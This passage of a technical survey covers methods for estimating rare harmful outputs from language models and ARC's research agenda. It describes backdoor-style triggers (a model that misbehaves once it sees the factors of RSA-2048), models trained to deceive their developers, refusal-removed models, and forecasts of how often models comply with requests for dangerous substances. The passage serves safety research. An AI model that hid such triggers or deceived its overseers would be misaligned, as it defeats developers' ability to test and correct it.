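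| a + 2b | p^(−5/9) | about 28,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| a + b | p^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the real model, a has one dimension and b has 511, so for most directions b would have nearly all the influence. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for an unusually important direction. After trying several, they chose the shortest vector that yields the target, which would be the most likely such vector if the whitened activations were normally distributed.

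This choice can also cause the opposite problem, putting too much into a and too little into b. In the four-point example, the shortest vector with a sum of at least 3 is (1.5, 1.5), which lies on the diagonal. Splitting along the diagonal would put the whole sum into a, and recombining would gain nothing. For a real target token, thousands of conditions have to hold at once, so b usually matters too, but nothing guarantees an even split.

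An uneven split makes the estimate noisy, which more samples can fix, but a failure of independence makes it wrong however many samples there are. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than the normal budget, its score improved but then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling. They infer that the independence assumption limits QLD, which seems right.

Consistent with this, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's raw estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Language model activations often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than under a normal distribution. A few dimensions also vary far more than the rest. Whitening evens out the variances and removes the correlations, but other kinds of dependence can remain.

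### How the four methods rank

These are the average Itakura–Saito losses over the eight input distributions, after the fitted correction:

| Model | Constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Overall, both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every depth, and QLD beats GLD. QLD is the best method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, "spanish" on the 1-layer model, though it beats one of the two importance sampling methods in nine others. It gets worse with depth, and on the 4-layer model the much cruder GLD beats it on "hex", "camel" and "icl".

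Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by the squared error of the logarithm, with a separate fit, and got the same overall order. The square root of the average error converts to a typical factor by which estimates are wrong, which on the 4-layer model is about 5 for MHIS, 7 to 8 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD, 12 for GLD and 14 for the constant guess. The targets span a factor of 10,000, so even the constant guess does fairly well, and MHIS only reduces the typical error from a factor of 14 to a factor of 5.

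The ranking depends heavily on the fitted correction, which a real user could not make. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with a loss of their own that stays finite when an estimate is zero. In a setting that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the order reverses:

| Model | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 443 | 453 |
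| 4 layers | 47 | 707 | 380 |

QLD beats both of the others in 22 of the 24 cases. The size of the gap means little, because ITGIS and MHIS return many zeros and the gap depends on how heavily those are penalized. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD's results by fixing a bug in the code that finds its direction. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in that code but did not expect them to matter. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to treat importance sampling as the better method overall. Importance sampling is better at telling likelier tokens from less likely ones when the correction is applied, but without the correction QLD at least gives a usable number for the rarest tokens, though usually one that is too high.

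Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), is another form of activation extrapolation. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to each whitened coordinate, then works towards the event in rounds, much as RareTrap does, but with activations instead of prompts. Each round keeps the 40% of activations that come closest to producing the target, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

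GA-AMLS has a lower squared error in log probability than QLD at all three depths, but it takes 300 to 400 times as long per token. QLD does better under losses that penalize underestimates severely, such as the Itakura–Saito loss, because it tends to overestimate.

GA-AMLS estimates also depend heavily on the assumed tail. In a check on 12 "hex" tokens with the 2-layer model, 8% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with the heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 92% with a normal one. Like QLD, GA-AMLS may count activations that no input can produce.

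### Limits of the experiment

The Alignment Research Center names two main limitations of the experiment: the input tokens are independent, and every event is a single output token at temperature 0. If one particular token were dangerous, a developer could filter it out. The behaviours that worry people involve long outputs or a series of actions, and the experiment did not test the four methods on those. GLD and QLD need only samples, so they could run on other input distributions without modification, but their assumptions might fit natural text better or worse than they fit independent tokens.

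The experiment also used only one small model of each depth, so it gives little basis for predicting how the methods would rank on a modern model. It may also understate what importance sampling can do, since ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple. ARC mentions that Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo might have done better. This method builds many texts in parallel and uses learned functions to favour the promising ones. ARC did not try it because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. Yang and colleagues object that, for a plain yes-or-no event, Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo needs examples of the event to learn from, and they object to the method of Angell and colleagues for the same reason.

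### Extrapolating from commoner events

Later work on full-size models also extrapolates, but from events common enough to count rather than from activations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of test queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

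Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n has halved the exponent, so the pattern predicts 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it.

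They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest values.

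A forecast from only ten points depends a lot on which queries are in the test set. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution, which an adversary would try to violate. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues think the curve could extend to billions of queries, but checking that would be too expensive.

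To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues replaced this measure with their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict how likely the worst of a set of new requests was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions agreed well with the remaining 70%.

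In their 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a single prompt and extrapolate between two models, Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that has lost most of its tendency to refuse. At each token they mix the two models' logits, with a weight α that runs from 0 for the altered model to 1 for the original. They count how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. As long as the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly along a straight line as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

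The figure of 30 comes from a sorting task. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with which the original model never complied in 100 replies, and tried to predict which would get at least one compliant reply in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. This is evidence that the method ranks prompts well, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, though the version they tested drew replies directly from the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

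Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) did check the rates themselves in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to make certain failures rarer, such as comparing secret passwords in a way that leaks information through timing. Then they reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the token probabilities and kept going past the original model until the failure was common. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at the setting they chose.

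That one batch gives both the failure rate and the slope of the line. For each failing reply, the token probabilities determine exactly how fast the reply becomes more or less likely as the setting changes. Averaging these rates over the failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 labelled replies, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failure rates as low as about 10⁻⁵.

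Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling. This was more accurate than extending the line for short code expressions, where the failure takes only one form. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, importance sampling sometimes made large errors that extending the line avoided.

Both groups stress that they observed the straight line and that no theorem guarantees it. Even if the line stays straight, errors in the slope matter more for rarer events. A 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6 when extrapolating from a failure rate of 12% to 10⁻⁵, and by a factor of about 6 when extrapolating to 10⁻⁹. Both methods also need a related model in which the failure is common enough to observe, whereas QLD can give an estimate when nobody has seen the event in any model.

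## Training a model against the estimate

Anyone who can estimate the probability of a bad output can also train the model to make that estimate smaller. Wu presents this as a generalisation of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model behave badly and train on them. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) envisions one optimisation that adjusts the input distribution D to raise the probability that the model sets off a catastrophe detector, and another that adjusts the model to lower it. Both optimisations depend on an estimate of that probability.

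### Where the training signal comes from

Only sampled inputs that produce the rare output contribute to an importance sampling estimate. Lowering the estimate therefore means changing what the model does on those inputs, which is essentially adversarial training. Any technique for finding such inputs can also become an importance sampling method if one can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x) for the inputs it finds. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on.

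Activation extrapolation can provide a training signal even when no sample produces the target. In the earlier GLD example, with a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, lowering the mean to −13 cuts the estimate by a factor of about 25, and differentiating the estimate shows which way to move each parameter. But training could also lower the estimate by making the model's ordinary behaviour more uniform, which shrinks the standard deviation, while the rare inputs that produce the target still produce it. Wu and Hilton proposed this kind of training but did not try it on their language models.

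Counting hits also doesn't provide a useful objective for gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. At temperature 0 an input either produces the target or does not, and a tiny change to the parameters almost never changes which happens, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. Developers instead train on a smooth substitute, such as the target's logit. Training a classifier directly for accuracy runs into the same problem, and Wu's thesis uses that case to test whether a computed estimate makes a better objective.

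### A test on very small networks

The task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list of random numbers. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the answer is 4. Wu used recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a few internal values after each. The networks in the main experiment have at most 90 parameters, too few to solve the task perfectly.

Wu's estimator, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP), calculates a network's accuracy from its weights without running any inputs:

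1. Divide the possible inputs into groups according to which number is largest and which is second, and approximate each group by a normal distribution.
2. Follow the groups through the network. Wherever the network applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero, split each group into inputs that make the value positive and inputs that make it negative. Compute a probability, mean and covariance for each half.
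3. Keep only the 10,000 most probable groups, since their number would otherwise double at every ReLU.
4. Add up the estimated probability that the correct answer gets the highest score.

For each of 16 network sizes, Wu trained five networks on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and kept the most accurate. Wu then trained that network further on GMHP and, separately, on two losses that use random samples. The first, sigmoid separation loss, is a smoothed count of errors, most sensitive to inputs on which the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer have nearly equal scores. The second, hook loss, penalises the network unless the right answer leads by a fixed margin.

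| Objective | Networks that became more accurate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GMHP | 11 of 16 | +0.5 |
| Sigmoid separation | 14 of 16 | +1.6 |
| Hook | 4 of 16 | −2.0 |

Wu calls this the first compelling case of such an estimator outperforming traditional machine learning. The claim holds for cross-entropy, but sigmoid separation, which uses ordinary sampling, did better than GMHP on 13 of the 16 networks. GMHP's approximations may be part of the reason. For lists of three numbers, Wu could calculate the accuracy exactly, and training one network on the exact value raised its accuracy by 1.6 points, from 83.8% to 85.4%, compared with a gain of 0.9 points from sigmoid separation.

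Training to raise the GMHP estimate also made five networks less accurate, so the estimate can diverge from the quantity it approximates even in a network this small. Their accuracies before this extra training ranged from about 29% to 86%. The experiment is evidence that a computed estimate can guide training, but it did not test whether such training makes rare events less likely.

### Why ARC still prefers the approach that lost

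Importance sampling beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but Hilton said in the talk that ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect methods that use a model's internals to do better eventually. One reason is the SHA-256 example, which works for any function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first 100 bits of f(x) are all zero. Anyone who finds this condition in the model's structure can estimate the probability of misbehavior as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Finding an input that triggers it would take about 10³⁰ attempts, so adversarial training would have no examples to train on.

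Hilton hopes that a method with access to the model's internals could find the branch that leads to the misbehaviour, and that training could then remove it. The argument establishes that searching for examples will not work for every possible model. It leaves open whether trained networks contain triggers like this, and whether anyone could find the branch in a real one.

*Competing with sampling* gives a simpler example. Suppose the catastrophe detector fires only when three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, all hold, and the structure of the model, the detector and D implies that the conditions are independent. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one case, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about 3 million runs.

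Three million samples is a bare minimum. A condition with probability 10⁻⁶ is missing from a million samples 37% of the time, so in about three attempts out of four at least one of the three conditions would not appear, and the product would be zero. With 100 million samples for each condition, the error of the product falls to about 17%, and the method still needs far fewer samples than direct sampling would. The assumption of independence matters much more than this sampling error. If the three conditions always occurred together, the joint probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

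### Modelling a network layer by layer

Exploiting structure in a real network requires a procedure that finds the structure automatically. The Alignment Research Center's theory post on tail risk starts with a simple one, which approximates the values in each layer of the combined model and detector by a multivariate normal distribution. This distribution is fully described by a mean for each value and a covariance for each pair. The procedure calculates each layer's means and covariances from those of the previous layer, up to the output. A red team could then choose the input mean and covariance that maximise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower that estimate.

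A single ReLU shows both the benefit and the cost. If z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of ReLU(z) is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. Take ReLU(x − 10) with x standard normal. The output is above zero with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which no sample would reveal but which the formula for the normal tail gives immediately.

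The error appears when the output of a ReLU feeds another layer. For a standard normal z, ReLU(z) has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. A normal distribution with those values puts a quarter of its probability below zero, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The procedure makes errors like this at every layer and treats them as unrelated.

They can be closely related. Suppose h is a complicated function that gives 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer passes on x together with h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. A normal distribution cannot capture the relation between x and h(x), so the procedure treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 0.5 probability of outputting 1. If a network made 30 such comparisons, each with a different h, and output 1 only if all of them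 agreed, the procedure would estimate that probability at about 10⁻⁹, when it is actually 1.

ARC considers the approach fundamentally flawed for this reason. An estimator would have to account for the fact that both layers perform the same computation, which means modelling all the layers together. But if the joint model allows combinations of values that no input can produce, its estimates will be wrong for networks that check their own consistency. If it allows only combinations that some input can produce, then assigning a catastrophe a nonzero probability requires knowing that some input causes one, which may be as hard as finding the input. ARC suggests working with summary quantities, such as means and covariances, that need not belong to any actual distribution.

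### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite aim, which it calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every network design, some mechanistic estimator that is given a short explanation of the particular network's structure does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation is a formal object that no human needs to understand, and it counts as short even if it is as long as the network.

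Write θ for the network's parameters, π for the explanation and M_θ(c, x) for the output, where x is the random input to average over and c is a further random input called the context. The estimator G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. The context is included because, without it, π could simply contain the answer.

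ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an estimator starts from an argument that a network's average output over n-bit inputs is 0, then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 checks give no structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. It would return 1 only if π contained an explanation of why the output is always 1.

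The bound is weak for rare events. If the output is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is about p, so the bound allows a squared error of about ε²p. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the bound whenever p is below about ε², and these are exactly the events that are too rare to sample. ARC's hope for rare events therefore depends on a further expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

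### A result for wide random networks

Wilson Wu (not Gabriel Wu), Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a mechanistic estimator can outperform sampling in one setting. The networks are multilayer perceptrons with n values in every layer and random, untrained weights. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate the average output of one network from its weights.

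The method, cumulant propagation, extends the layer-by-layer normal model. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution: the first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal. In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants are small because each value is a sum of many randomly weighted terms and is therefore close to normal. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ.

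The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions (the functions applied to each value between layers), as n grows. If ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², the method achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²). Sampling takes O(n²/ε²), so the method is faster by a factor of n. The error is averaged over random choices of the weights, so the error for an individual network could be larger.

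With ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The advantage in running time is smaller, which Wu and colleagues attribute mostly to unoptimised code.

The theorem covers averages and doesn't guarantee relative accuracy for rare events, but Wu and colleagues tested those separately. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶. It did better than naive sampling, two ways of extrapolating from samples, and simply estimating zero for probabilities down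 to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, no method did much better than estimating zero. They did not test importance sampling, the approach that did best in 2024, so we don't yet know which of the two approaches is better, even for these networks.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using a calculated estimate of the loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that a calculated estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors vary and tend to cancel. Another is that the method's guarantees apply only to random weights, and training makes the weights less random. For trained networks, ARC proposes separating the structure that training has added from a remainder that still behaves like noise, but it has no working method for this yet.

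### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from late 2023 to early 2025, wrote a detailed criticism of the programme after leaving. According to the outside assessment *ARC's research agenda*, Matolcsi gives the full plan almost no chance of success and reports that ARC's researchers usually give the ambitious version a 10% to 20% chance. A researcher who had returned to ARC commented in 2026 on Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, writing that ARC's answers to most of the questions in the post had become clearer and easier to falsify, though perhaps no more comforting.

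Matolcsi regards Wu and Hilton's paper as a negative result for ARC's ideas, because QLD, the method they inspired, performed worse than importance sampling. ARC does not dispute the result. Hilton told the audience that methods that ignore a model's internals were performing best, and that ARC had gone back to simpler networks. Matolcsi's reading fits the published scores, but Parulekar and Liu's rescoring without the fitted correction favours QLD. Matolcsi agrees that first experiments cannot settle the matter.

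Another objection is that the true probability can depend on correlations in the world that the model does not contain. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the joint probability is 8 × 10⁻¹², but if they tend to occur together it could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁴. The true value cannot be determined by analysing the model alone. ARC holds that an estimate need only reflect what the model has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi replies that this would not help to predict ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually has no information about how often users will trigger it. He adds that nobody at ARC made the standard clear.

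The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of its researchers, gives a newer answer, which is to learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic analysis only for the model. It argues that this is safe because training may have shaped the model to deceive its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's inputs that way. This seems reasonable for common inputs, but samples will include few or no examples of a rare combination, so the estimate will depend on assumptions about the tail. The overview says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

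Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can construct suitable input distributions. They would have to be realistic enough to fool a capable model and broad enough to include a trigger that nobody has identified. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers cannot get right. For example, if they don't know who will be president in 2032, they can draw the name at random. Some combinations of random details will then look convincing. The estimator might find three neurons that each respond to one detail and cause the bad behaviour when all of them fire. Not every sample has to be realistic under this approach, but the estimator has to handle very small probabilities. With ten details and 100 options for each, a single convincing combination has probability 10⁻²⁰.

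Even with a good distribution, training might exploit errors in the estimate and lower it without lowering the risk, as in the GLD example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build an estimator that withstands this by observing the whole training process. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its finished code beyond its inputs and outputs, and a trained network might be equally hard to understand. Recording each piece of structure as training adds it could avoid this problem. But ARC writes in its overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

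The hardest case is a model that misbehaves only after a particular signal. In an example Matolcsi takes from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, the model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, and their appearance would show that its training ended long ago. A random guess at one of the two primes would be right with probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, far too small to guide training.

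Hilton suggests that one could define a distribution indirectly, without being able to produce an input from it, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. In the same way, testers could specify "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". This would help only if they had thought of that signal and had an estimator that could handle such definitions. For signals they have not thought of, the Alignment Research Center hopes to understand future inputs as well as the AI system does, by starting from an estimate that treats the network as random and updating it with the information that training uses. Matolcsi objects that finding out what signal a scheming model expects is the old problem of extracting knowledge that a model withholds, and sees no proposed solution.
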